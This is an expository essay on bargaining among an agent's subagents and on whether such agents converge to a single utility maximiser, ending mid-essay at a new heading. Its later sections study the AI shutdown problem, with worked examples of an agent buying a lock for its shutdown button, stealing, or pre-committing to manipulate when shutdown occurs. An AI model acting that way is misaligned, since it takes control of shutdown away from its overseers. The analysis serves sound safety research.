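# Bargaining among the subagents of a single agent, and how far it departs from maximising one utility function

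## One agent described as several: terms and rules

A subagent is a part of an agent that someone models as having its own goals, beliefs or bids. A person who wants both to finish a chapter and to go to bed can be described this way, and writers on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they decide) describe firms, markets and machines the same way. When the parts disagree, something has to settle what the whole does, such as a contract between them, a vote, a record of good predictions, money in an internal market, or the amount of computation each part controls. The result is usually compared with a single expected utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. How far the whole departs from this standard depends on how the parts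 divide influence, meaning how strongly each part's goals count in what the whole does.

### Description, mechanism and design

People who speak of subagents may be describing an agent's behaviour, making a claim about its internal mechanism, or proposing a design. An argument that works for one of these purposes can fail for another.

The essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that chooses pizza toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese and both toppings to either one alone, but between pepperoni and mushroom it keeps whichever it already has. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks the two nor treats them as equally good. (An indifferent agent would swap one for the other if paid a penny.) No utility function over toppings reproduces this refusal to trade, but a committee of two does if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms,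 and any change needs both votes. The essay generalises this to any preferences without cycles over finitely many options, which match the choices of some committee of utility maximisers that must agree unanimously. This result is only about outward choices, so the committee would describe a lookup table that made the same choices just as well.

A claim about mechanism is a claim that the parts are distinct processes inside the agent, which an investigator could in principle find. *Why Subagents?* makes such a claim, but only as a bet that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several optimisers negotiating than like a single optimiser. The committee result gives this bet little support, because it applies to anything with acyclic preferences, whatever its internal structure. Expected utility theory does not establish a mechanism either. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry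 *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers merely act as if they maximise expected utility, and need not have the concept.

When someone designs an agent made of subagents, they decide what the subagents are and how they settle disagreements. John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed an AI system in which one subagent pursues a task and another pursues shutdown. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* quotes their plan to give every subagent a veto and to give most of the bargaining power to the one that does not want shutdown. Because the builder specifies the subagents, the question is whether the whole system behaves as intended, not whether the subagents really exist. The intended behaviour is the idealised design against which one compares the actual dynamics. This design need not be a perfect maximiser. *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle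 of healthy minds* uses a looser standard, coherence, which an agent has to the extent that its subagents can act as a functional coalition despite disagreeing.

### Minsky's society

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky made the best-known claim about mechanism, that a mind consists of many small processes, which he named agents, each "mindless by itself" (*Prologue*). Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces this idea to conversations between Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s, after they and their students had built a robot that used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures of children's blocks. No single method worked even for this task. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

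Minsky's parts can come into conflict. In the section *Conflict*, a child's mind contains Builder, which stacks blocks, and Wrecker, which knocks them down, both under a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks. If Builder and Wrecker cannot settle whether the tower is tall enough, their conflict weakens Play-with-Blocks against its rivals, Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play itself, and Eat or Sleep may take control. Minsky calls this the Principle of Non-Compromise. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces the book's wording, in which other agents take over and the conflicting ones are "dismissed". By 1994, in *Negative Expertise*, Minsky was calling the parties to a serious internal conflict "subagents", and he proposed inhibiting them so that others could take over.

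In Minsky's picture, then, influence shifts among agents without bargaining. In his *ONR Final Report 1988*, he argued that specialised agencies use different internal languages, cannot understand one another, and mostly exploit each other's effects without knowing how those effects are produced. Other agencies have to manage them, or they will clash over limited resources. Singh likewise warns against picturing these societies as human communities, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are not. The warning applies with some force to later theories of bargaining, because a party to a bargain must be able to rank gambles and recognise a good offer, and an agent like Builder can do much less than that. Anyone who treats the parts of a real mind as negotiators is assuming that those parts have these abilities, and needs to justify the assumption.

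### The single maximiser

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account in 1944 of when an agent counts as an expected utility maximiser. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms, here in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives them:

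- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: its preference between two lotteries survives when each is mixed, with the same probability, with a third.

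An agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four conditions.

Independence is the least obvious of the four, and an example from the economist Maurice Allais shows what it rules out. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, you can have $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the sure money. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so you choose between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many of the same people now prefer the $2,500. The two choices differ only in what the 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. Under independence they should therefore make no difference, so no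 expected utility maximiser has this pair of preferences.

The pizza committee violates the completeness axiom, and some theorists who want a coalition of parts to remain a coalition reject the independence axiom.

The theorem fixes an agent's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales, which matters when there are two utility functions to combine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and both find Bangkok exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Their preferences match perfectly, but Cardiff may delight one of them and be only the least bad of three poor options for the other. Preferences alone therefore provide no common unit for comparing the utilities of two people, or of two subagents within one agent.

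### Harsanyi's weighted sum

A novelist with a free day has two subagents, a writer and an idler. She can write all day, which is worth 10 to the writer and 0 to the idler; rest all day, which is worth 0 to the writer and 10 to the idler; or split the day, which is worth 6 to each. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the subagents get if they cannot agree. Here both get 0, because the default action is to waste the day. A veto is a subagent's right to block a proposal, so that the default action happens instead. A subagent with a veto therefore never has to accept less than its disagreement payoff.

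All three plans are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative makes one subagent better off without making the other worse off. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since even a plan that gives the writer everything can meet it.

Harsanyi (1955) showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, the weak demand that the group respect its members' unanimous preferences determines the form of its utility function. As *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) restates the theorem, that function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) isolates the first step of the reasoning, which is that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The value the group assigns to a lottery can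 therefore depend only on the list of its members' expected utilities. Because the group also obeys independence, the value it assigns to a mixture of lotteries must be the average of the values it assigns to those lotteries, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. This makes the group's value a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, put the result in the form most useful for subagents. They write about principals, the people, firms or states on whose behalf one machine acts, but the mathematics does not care whether the parties sit inside the agent or outside it. If the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises

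w₁ × E[u₁] + w₂ × E[u₂]

for some fixed, non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, where E stands for the expected value. Shared beliefs matter because both expectations then use the same probabilities. One can fold the two utility functions into a single function, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, and the whole is an ordinary expected utility maximiser that happens to have a composite goal. (Where beliefs differ, Critch and Russell show, the fixed sum no longer suffices.)

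The proof also requires that the agent can randomise between policies. Suppose splitting the day were worth only 4 to each subagent. Among the three pure plans, the split would still be Pareto optimal, but no weights would select it, because either writing or resting would always have a weighted score of at least 5. A coin toss between writing and resting would give each subagent 5 in expectation, so the split is not Pareto optimal if the agent can randomise.

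Harsanyi presented his theorem as a foundation for utilitarian ethics, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount how Amartya Sen later criticised it as hardly relevant to that field. Someone who uses the theorem to describe the parts of one agent can set that dispute aside, but the choice of weights still matters. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem allows unequal weights, so some members may count for more than others. The theorem guarantees that weights exist but does not determine what they should be. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* credits Dhillon and Mertens with one proposal, which is to rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and then add them up. The novelist would then score 1 for writing, 1 for resting and 1.2 for splitting the day. This convention is tidy, but it needs axioms beyond Harsanyi's.

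### Nash's product

John Nash approached the problem in 1950 from the side of the bargain. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* lists the four conditions that he placed on a solution. Changing the zero or the unit of anyone's utility scale must leave the outcome alone. The outcome must be Pareto optimal. Adding options that the parties would reject anyway must not alter it. And it must not depend on which party carries the label "player 1". One rule meets all four: choose the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Dropping the last condition, symmetry, makes room for unequal parties, and the rule becomes to maximise

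(u₁ − d₁)^a₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^a₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs and the exponents a₁ and a₂ are the parties' bargaining powers, which here add up to 1.

The writer gets 0.7 and the idler 0.3, and these numbers serve first as weights in a sum and then as exponents in a product.

| Plan | Writer | Idler | Weighted sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all day | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
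| Rest all day | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Split the day | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The sum favours writing all day, which gives the idler nothing. The product favours splitting the day, because any plan that leaves either subagent with no gain scores zero, however well the other does. Multiplying all the idler's utilities by ten does not change its preferences, but it changes the weighted sums to 7 for writing all day, 30 for resting all day and 22.2 for splitting the day. The sum then favours resting all day, while the product still favours the split. A weight of 0.7 in the sum is therefore meaningful only once the units are fixed, but an exponent of 0.7 in the product does not depend on the units.

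That robustness has a drawback, which appears once the novelist may randomise. Her best bargain under the Nash rule is then to split the day with probability three quarters and write all day with probability one quarter. In expectation this gives the writer 7 and the idler 4.5, for a Nash product of about 6.13, which beats the 6 she gets from splitting the day for certain. She strictly prefers the lottery to either of its outcomes, which violates independence, because mixing the better of two options with the worse cannot improve on the better one. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* counts it as an elegant feature of Nash bargaining that the whole remains a utility maximiser, but its agent multiplies the utilities within each outcome and then takes the expectation, whereas Nash's own rule multiplies the expected utilities. Under the paper's method, the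 lottery scores 4.5, so the novelist splits the day for certain.

The lottery is Pareto optimal, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must also maximise some weighted sum of the two subagents' utilities. It does so, tied with its two ingredients, when the weights are 0.6 for the writer and 0.4 for the idler, which differ from their bargaining powers of 0.7 and 0.3. In general, the weight that a Nash bargain implies for a subagent is proportional to its bargaining power divided by its gain, here 0.7/7 for the writer and 0.3/4.5 for the idler. Now suppose that a wasted day is worth 5 to the idler because it is half a rest. The idler will then veto writing all day. The best bargain becomes a seven-eighths chance of splitting the day and a one-eighth chance of resting, worth 5.25 to the writer and 6.5 to the idler, and the implied weights become 0.4 for the writer and 0.6 for the idler. The weights swapped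 only because the consequence of failing to agree changed, since the plans and the bargaining powers stayed the same.

A single maximiser with fixed weights could reproduce either of these bargains but not both. Similarly, *Why Subagents?* explains that a market generally has no utility function, because the distribution of wealth among its traders is a hidden variable that changes as they trade. For any agent made of subagents, we therefore need to find out what sets the weights and whether they change once the agent begins to act.

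## The view that the parts merge into one utility maximiser

The subagents may agree on the weights and then have no reason to change them. If they can make binding agreements, they will trade away their vetoes as long as every subagent gains. Once no such trade is left, the agent as a whole ranks its options as a single utility maximiser would. John Wentworth defended the opposite view in 2019 and gave it up in 2023. His critics doubt that what holds for a committee of subagents with vetoes holds for every agent with incomplete preferences.

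### A committee that nobody can exploit

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth disputes the common claim that a system either maximises some utility function or is open to exploitation. The standard form of exploitation is the money pump, in which an agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C pays a little for each swap and ends up with what it started with and less money. A committee whose members all hold vetoes is safe from this. A paid round trip would leave every member worse off, so each member would be harmed by at least one step and would veto it.

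The number of members the committee needs depends on the agent's preferences. Wentworth places each option in a space with one axis per member, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first lies higher on every axis. The smallest number of axes that makes this possible is the order dimension of the preferences. Complete preferences need only one axis, which is an ordinary utility function. The committee with a pepperoni member and a mushroom member needs two.

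Wentworth thought such committees common because many systems have a hidden internal state. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Splitting "New York" into two states, one for each route, makes these preferences consistent. The traveller can never move directly from one state to the other, and so has no preference between them. In a market, the distribution of wealth is the hidden state, since the traders will never spontaneously vote to redistribute their money. Markets were therefore Wentworth's main example of a system that has no utility function even though nobody can pump it for money.

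He left uncertainty out of the essay, and the argument that later changed his mind depends on it.

### Contracts that remove the vetoes

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that a market of utility maximisers would become a utility maximiser itself. Wentworth's model let the traders exchange goods but not sign contracts. Suppose that Alice and Bob will receive one of two offers, with equal chances. In one, Alice pays $1 and Bob receives $3, and in the other the roles are reversed. If each can veto the offer when it arrives, whoever would have to pay will block it. The market never loses money this way, but Alice and Bob would both prefer to agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, because each would then gain $1 on average.

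Wentworth came to agree, and he and David Lorell set out the case in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Their example is a pizza that the two of them must share, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David hold one pizza at a time, and sometimes someone offers them another in exchange. They swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they therefore have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. This lack of preference can't be a tie, because anchovy would then be worth as much as mushroom and as much as pepperoni. That would make mushroom and pepperoni equal, but both men prefer pepperoni.

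In the obvious contract, each gives up one veto. John stops blocking the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops blocking the move from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer turns up.

Suppose they hold mushroom with probability 0.2 and anchovy with probability 0.8, and that one more offer is coming. If they hold mushroom, the offer will be anchovy, and if they hold anchovy, it will be pepperoni. Their options then look like this:

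| Policy | Final chances | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | mushroom 0.2, anchovy 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Accept every trade | anchovy 0.2, pepperoni 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Accept only the mushroom trade | anchovy 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Accept the mushroom trade and a quarter of the anchovy trades | anchovy 0.8, pepperoni 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

David refuses the simple contract because accepting every trade cuts his expected utility from 2.6 to 2.2. John refuses to give up his veto for nothing because that would cut his from 1.2 to 1.0. The solution is a randomised contract that accepts all the mushroom trades, which moves 0.2 of probability into anchovy, and a quarter of the anchovy trades, which moves 0.2 out again. The chance of anchovy is unchanged, and a 0.2 chance of mushroom has become a 0.2 chance of pepperoni. Both men gain, and they would gain with any other utilities in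 the table that kept their rankings of these two toppings.

In Wentworth and Lorell's version, the pair randomises once, when signing the contract, and David has a one-in-four chance of losing his veto for good. If he loses it, the pair has the complete ranking above. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy share second place and the pair sticks with whichever it has. A utility function can represent either result. The contract also fits Harsanyi's weighted sum. If David's utilities get a weight of two thirds and John's one third, anchovy and pepperoni are both worth 7/3 and mushroom is worth 4/3, so a single maximiser with those weights would accept either result of the draw.

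### From one pizza to any agent with gaps

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete when it prefers some state B to a state A but has no preference between a third state C and either of them. In the pizza case, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. They claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always do better by its own standards by adding the missing preferences, possibly at random.

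The proof follows the pizza contract. With probability p, the agent adds a preference for C over A, which makes C more frequent. With probability q, it adds a preference for B over C, which makes C less frequent. Both probabilities start at 1. If C is then rarer than it was originally, q is lowered to compensate, and if C is more common, p is lowered instead. Because the frequency of C changes continuously, some value must restore it exactly, and the net effect is to shift some probability from A to B. In the worked example, setting both to 1 cuts the chance of anchovy from 0.8 to 0.2, and lowering q to a quarter restores it to 0.8.

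If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function already fits them. To prove this, one groups together the states that the agent does not rank against each other, then shows that if the agent prefers some state in one group to some state in another, it prefers every state in the first group to every state in the second. The groups can therefore be ranked from worst to best, and each state's utility is its group's position in that ranking. Combining this with the other half of the argument, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable once contracts are possible.

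The committee from the 2019 essay passes this test. It lacks a preference only between pepperoni and mushroom, and no third topping makes the incompleteness strong, so Wentworth and Lorell would give the two toppings equal utility. (They let a maximiser keep what it has when two options tie.) But if the committee holds pepperoni and refuses mushroom plus a penny, it has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, with or without the penny, although it prefers mushroom with the penny to mushroom alone. Its preferences are then strongly incomplete, and it has something to gain from a contract. The result therefore depends on whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice.

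The argument is consistent with the earlier result that nobody can exploit a vetoing committee, but it refutes the suggestion that such a committee has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell offer it as an intuitive sketch and admit that it does not fully address how turning A into B can alter the trades available later. They expect those later effects to be favourable if each subagent's utilities already include the value of future trades.

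Most economists hold that real markets have no representative agent, meaning no single utility maximiser whose preferences summarise the market's. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, if so, there should be contracts that would benefit everybody, and a third party could take a share of the gains for arranging them. They ask why economists have not become rich this way. The question also counts somewhat against their own model, because many people would like to be rich and so have a reason to arrange such contracts. If the contracts still go unmade, arranging them may cost more than they are worth, and subagents inside a single agent could face the same problem.

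### What the contract depends on

In the pizza model, John and David judge each trade only by the topping in front of them. They never take a worse pizza in the hope of trading it for a better one, yet they sign a contract solely for the sake of future trades. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. They think it is reasonable when something external, such as a designer, evolution or machine-learning training, sets the preferences in advance. If the subagents do look ahead while trading, one should replace their utilities with the value they expect from each pizza over the remaining time. Mushroom might then be worth a lot because vegetarians keep offering sausage for it, and worth less as the last chance to trade approaches. A contract about fixed preferences would no longer be enough, and the subagents would have to agree on a policy for what to do as time passes and news comes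 in.

The two must also expect the same offers. Otherwise there may be no fraction of the anchovy trades that both find attractive, though they could then bet on their disagreement. The contract must be binding as well, because once David has given up his veto, he loses a unit of utility with each swap of anchovy for pepperoni and would rather take the veto back.

The two still have to agree on the terms. If John lets every mushroom trade through, both gain as long as David accepts more than an eighth and less than half of the anchovy trades. At an eighth, David gets 2.9 and John is no better off than before. At a half, John gets 1.8 and David is no better off. The Nash bargain with equal bargaining powers is five sixteenths, which gives David 2.75 and John 1.5. The weights of two thirds and one third do not help them choose, because every one of these contracts has the same weighted score.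 If they fail to agree, both vetoes stay and the waste continues. Wentworth and Lorell say that an agent could end up with dominated preferences only through a bargaining breakdown of this kind. This limits the claim, since the agent's preferences may stay incomplete for as long as two stubborn subagents keep bargaining.

### Incomplete preferences that waste nothing

The essay summarises its conclusion as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that does better by the agent's own preferences. Petersen (2023) set out to prove the essay's conclusion false in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

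He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it could have done otherwise. Having incomplete preferences does not by itself make an agent invulnerable. For example, an agent might prefer pepperoni to mushroom, have no preference between anchovy and either of them, and pick arbitrarily when it has no preference. If it holds pepperoni and is offered a swap for anchovy, then a swap from anchovy to mushroom, it may accept both and end up with mushroom, although it could have kept the pepperoni.

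Petersen's remedy is Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing among whole plans. It adapts a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* as part of an argument that rational preferences need not be complete. Under Bradley's rule, the agent first discards every option it likes less than some other option, then discards any option it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this to plans and adds that the agent must not pick a plan that another acceptable plan has beaten at an earlier point. In the example, the agent may keep the pepperoni or take the anchovy. If it takes the anchovy, it must refuse the mushroom, because it could have had pepperoni. Petersen proves that an agent is invulnerable if it follows the rule and reasons backwards from the end of its decision tree, even when chance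 affects what happens.

The same rule applies to the shared pizza if we treat John and David as a single agent. This agent prefers one plan to another only if the plan gives both men more utility. If the randomised plan is available, refusing every trade is dominated, so the rule excludes it. The rule still allows the agent to accept only the mushroom trade (3.0 for David and 1.0 for John) or every trade (2.2 for David and 2.6 for John), and it does not rank these two plans. The agent avoids dominated plans, but its preferences are as incomplete as before. The rule also does not protect the agent's parts, since accepting only the mushroom trade gives John less than the 1.2 his veto would have guaranteed.

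So Petersen shows that an agent that avoids waste does not necessarily have a utility function. He thinks Wentworth and Lorell concluded otherwise because they assumed an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. His theorem does not refute their claim about subagents with vetoes, which do gain from contracts if they can make them.

### Whether the gaps close anyway

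An agent could satisfy Petersen's rule and still, after enough choices, come to act as if its preferences were complete. He calls this trammelling. He and Eric Chen argue that trammelling does not occur when the agent knows its decision tree or can assign probabilities to the ways it might unfold. Several plans were acceptable at the start, and carrying out one of them does not show that the agent preferred it.

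The harder case is an agent that meets options it had never considered. Petersen shows that such an agent's earlier choices can restrict its later ones, but only up to a limit. For example, someone might compare jobs by pay within a city but be unable to compare jobs in different cities. New offers may rule out all but the best-paid job in each city, but the choice among those jobs stays open however many offers arrive. In general, at least as many options stay open as there are classes of mutually comparable options. The proof assumes that the new parts of the tree contain no chance events, and Petersen notes that the argument for known trees is conceptual.

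Wentworth replied that this only moves the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. The other plans it might have picked matter little to someone who has to live with what it does. Petersen answered that complete preferences would predict the wrong behaviour the next time. An agent that takes anchovy over pepperoni today may take pepperoni tomorrow. It is not indifferent between them either, because it might still take pepperoni if the anchovy were slightly better.

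Another participant in the exchange raised a more damaging case. The agent must choose between mushroom, which is final, and anchovy, which it can later swap for pepperoni. It has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, but Petersen's rule makes it take the anchovy every time, because taking the mushroom would give up a chance of pepperoni. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, so neither has become compulsory. That is correct about the final outcome, but the agent still reliably chooses anchovy over mushroom at the first step, and an observer who saw only that step would call it a preference.

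### Gaps without subagents

Petersen also pointed out that his results do not rely on subagents. Combining several maximisers into a group is one way to get incomplete preferences, but an agent without subagents may also fail to rank some pairs of options, perhaps because it lacks the information or time to compare them. The vetoing committee is then only a description of the agent's choices, with no real members who could change those choices by agreeing to a contract.

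Wentworth answered that subagents only make the argument easier to follow. If imaginary subagents would trade, then a plain agent with the same preferences would commit itself in advance to act as though they had traded. He added that he had never worked through the mathematics. The participant who raised the mushroom case argued similarly that an agent could notice how its preferences divide into parts and trade the parts off against each other for its own benefit. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, rather than its supposed members, would strictly prefer to what his rule gives it. By his theorem there should be none, since any plan the agent strictly preferred would already have replaced the one it chose.

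Part of the disagreement comes from two readings of "no preference". Wentworth takes it to mean that the agent keeps what it has, and Petersen takes it to mean that the agent may pick either option. On Wentworth's reading, the agent will turn down chains of swaps that would have left it better off, so it could gain from a contract. An agent that may pick either option can make those swaps if it plans ahead.

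### Agents that do not mind being shut down

Wentworth returned to the subject because of Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. The theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent does not mind tampering with its shutdown button as such. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects with the button unpressed to the one it expects with the button pressed will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed. An agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

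Complete preferences make it hard to avoid both. Suppose a useful agent prefers a long run in which it earns $2 to one in which it earns $1. If it is indifferent between the $1 run and being shut down early, it must prefer the $2 run to being shut down early. The agent can therefore be indifferent between early shutdown and at most one of the two long runs, and it will care about the button in the other case. Thornley wants an agent that has no preference between early shutdown and either run. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness, and they wrote "So much for that idea" under the heading of AI alignment.

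Thornley develops the proposal further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), where he suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown, so the agent ranks two trajectories only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. In training, the agent goes through a series of identical episodes, with its memory wiped between them. It gets less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length, so it earns the most by choosing the length at random. Thornley and colleagues write in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) that having no preference between trajectories of different lengths will "plausibly" stop the agent from spending resources to change when shutdown happens.

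The 2025 paper also proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies what Thornley calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose an agent will earn $5 if it is shut down today and $20 if it runs until tomorrow. It has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down today, but for $1 it can buy a lock for the shutdown button that cuts the chance to 10 per cent. Buying the lock raises its expected earnings from $6.50 to $17.50, so an ordinary maximiser buys it. The neutral agent does not, because with the lock it would earn $4 instead of $5 if shut down today, and $19 instead of $20 if shut down tomorrow.

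The same indifference makes the agent reckless. If a theft would bring in an extra $1 but make shutdown today almost certain, the agent steals, because stealing earns it more for each length of time it might run. Thorstad argues more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance.

Thornley's proof shows how an agent behaves if it has POST and meets the other conditions. Wentworth and Lorell dispute that an agent would keep its gaps if it could close them, and the proof does not establish that it would. In his exchange with Petersen, Wentworth imagined two subagents, one that prefers the button pressed and one that prefers it unpressed. He worried that they would trade, so that the whole agent would cause shutdown in some situations and prevent it in others.

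Neutrality alone may not rule out such a trade. Suppose the agent will get one of two tasks, with equal chances. The first is worth $8 if shutdown comes today and $10 if it comes tomorrow, and the second is worth $2 today and $20 tomorrow. If the agent doesn't interfere, the shutdown button is equally likely to be pressed today or tomorrow in either task, so the agent earns $5 on average when shutdown comes today and $15 when it comes tomorrow. For $1, it could ensure that shutdown always comes today in the first task and tomorrow in the second. The overall chance of early shutdown would still be one half, like the chance of anchovy in the pizza contract, but the averages would rise to $7 and $19. An agent that ignores how likely each shutdown day is would adopt this policy if it had to commit itself before learning its task. Once it knows the task, interfering would only lose it $1, whichever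 day shutdown comes, so it leaves the button alone.

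## The view that a coalition of parts remains a coalition

Wentworth and Lorell expect subagents that can sign contracts to end up as a single utility maximiser. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects many capable agents to remain coalitions, groups of subagents that act as one agent while each keeps a separate claim on the group's decisions. He doubts that the subagents can foresee enough, or trust each other enough, to hand all decisions over to a single utility function.

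### Goals that protect themselves

*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) sets out the idea. An agent has a reason to preserve its goals, because once it has changed them it will not want to change them back. But it also has a reason to revise them as its concepts change. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who later concludes that there are no souls and no heaven. He could keep the goal only by reasoning about a world he no longer believes in. Dropping the goal or adapting it, for instance by trying to avoid torture while he is alive, would be more sensible.

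To reason about this trade-off, Ngo makes three assumptions:

- An agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and pursue their own interests, including their own survival.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others over how they change.
- Outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

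The goals of an agent like this depend heavily on where it started. A crude goal that gained influence early can keep that influence after the other goals have become far more sophisticated, as Ngo thinks childhood goals do in adults. An agent that maximises one simple quantity is then a limiting case, in which the drive to systematise has overwhelming bargaining power.

Ngo concedes that none of this is obvious. A broad worldview inside a mind might understand its situation, but this is less plausible for smaller parts, such as Minsky's Builder. The second assumption fails if something outside the agent decides how its goals change, as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, does for AI systems. Ngo replies that such systems could come to influence their own training, for example by creating the data or choosing what to explore. The third assumption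 needs agreements that hold without an outside enforcer, and he leaves open whether such agreements exist.

Ngo also raises a problem that the economist Robin Hanson has described in organisations, which grow dysfunctional as the separation between their departments breaks down. A coalition risks the same problem by letting many subagents weigh in on every decision. It could give each subagent a clear remit, or reorganise them from time to time, but subagents may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above. Ngo's positive evidence is mostly analogy, such as the American states, which formed a union and kept rights of their own. These analogies show that coalitions can last, but not that a more capable agent would choose to remain one.

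### One cake and two claimants

In 2025 Ngo added an argument that does not depend on these assumptions. Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much of it they get, and they want to merge into one maximiser. By Harsanyi's theorem, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent does not care who gets the cake, and a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them. Whatever the weights, the merged agent has no reason to value a fair division as such.

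Suppose Alice and Bob are bargaining over one indivisible cake, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Nash's rule maximises the product of their gains, so giving the cake to either of them scores 1 × 0 = 0. Tossing a fair coin for it gives each an expected utility of 1/2, for a product of 1/4, so the rule ranks the coin toss strictly above either certain outcome. As with the novelist's lottery, no expected utility maximiser can have this preference.

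The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case against Harsanyi in 1967. If society is indifferent between giving a benefit to one person and giving it to another, the independence axiom implies that it must also be indifferent between choosing either person outright and deciding by coin toss. Diamond thought the toss better, because it gives both people a fair chance. He accepted the axiom for individuals but not for society.

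Scott Garrabrant applies the objection to single agents as well. He calls his alternative geometric rationality, and introduced it in a series of essays that began with *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022). A geometrically rational agent with two subagents ranks lotteries by

(E[u₁])^a₁ × (E[u₂])^a₂

where the exponents add up to 1 and each utility is measured from a zero point, such as the disagreement payoff. With only one subagent, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains why a second subagent makes such a difference. An expected utility is a weighted sum, so shifting all the probability onto the best outcome never lowers it. When one multiplies two such sums, the result includes terms that combine Alice's payoff from one outcome with Bob's payoff from another, and those terms vanish unless both outcomes have some chance of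 happening.

Before multiplying the subagents' gains, the agent must discard every option that leaves any subagent below its zero point, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In these essays, Garrabrant says little about where the zero points should come from when an agent makes many decisions in a changing world.

### Fairness towards what might have happened

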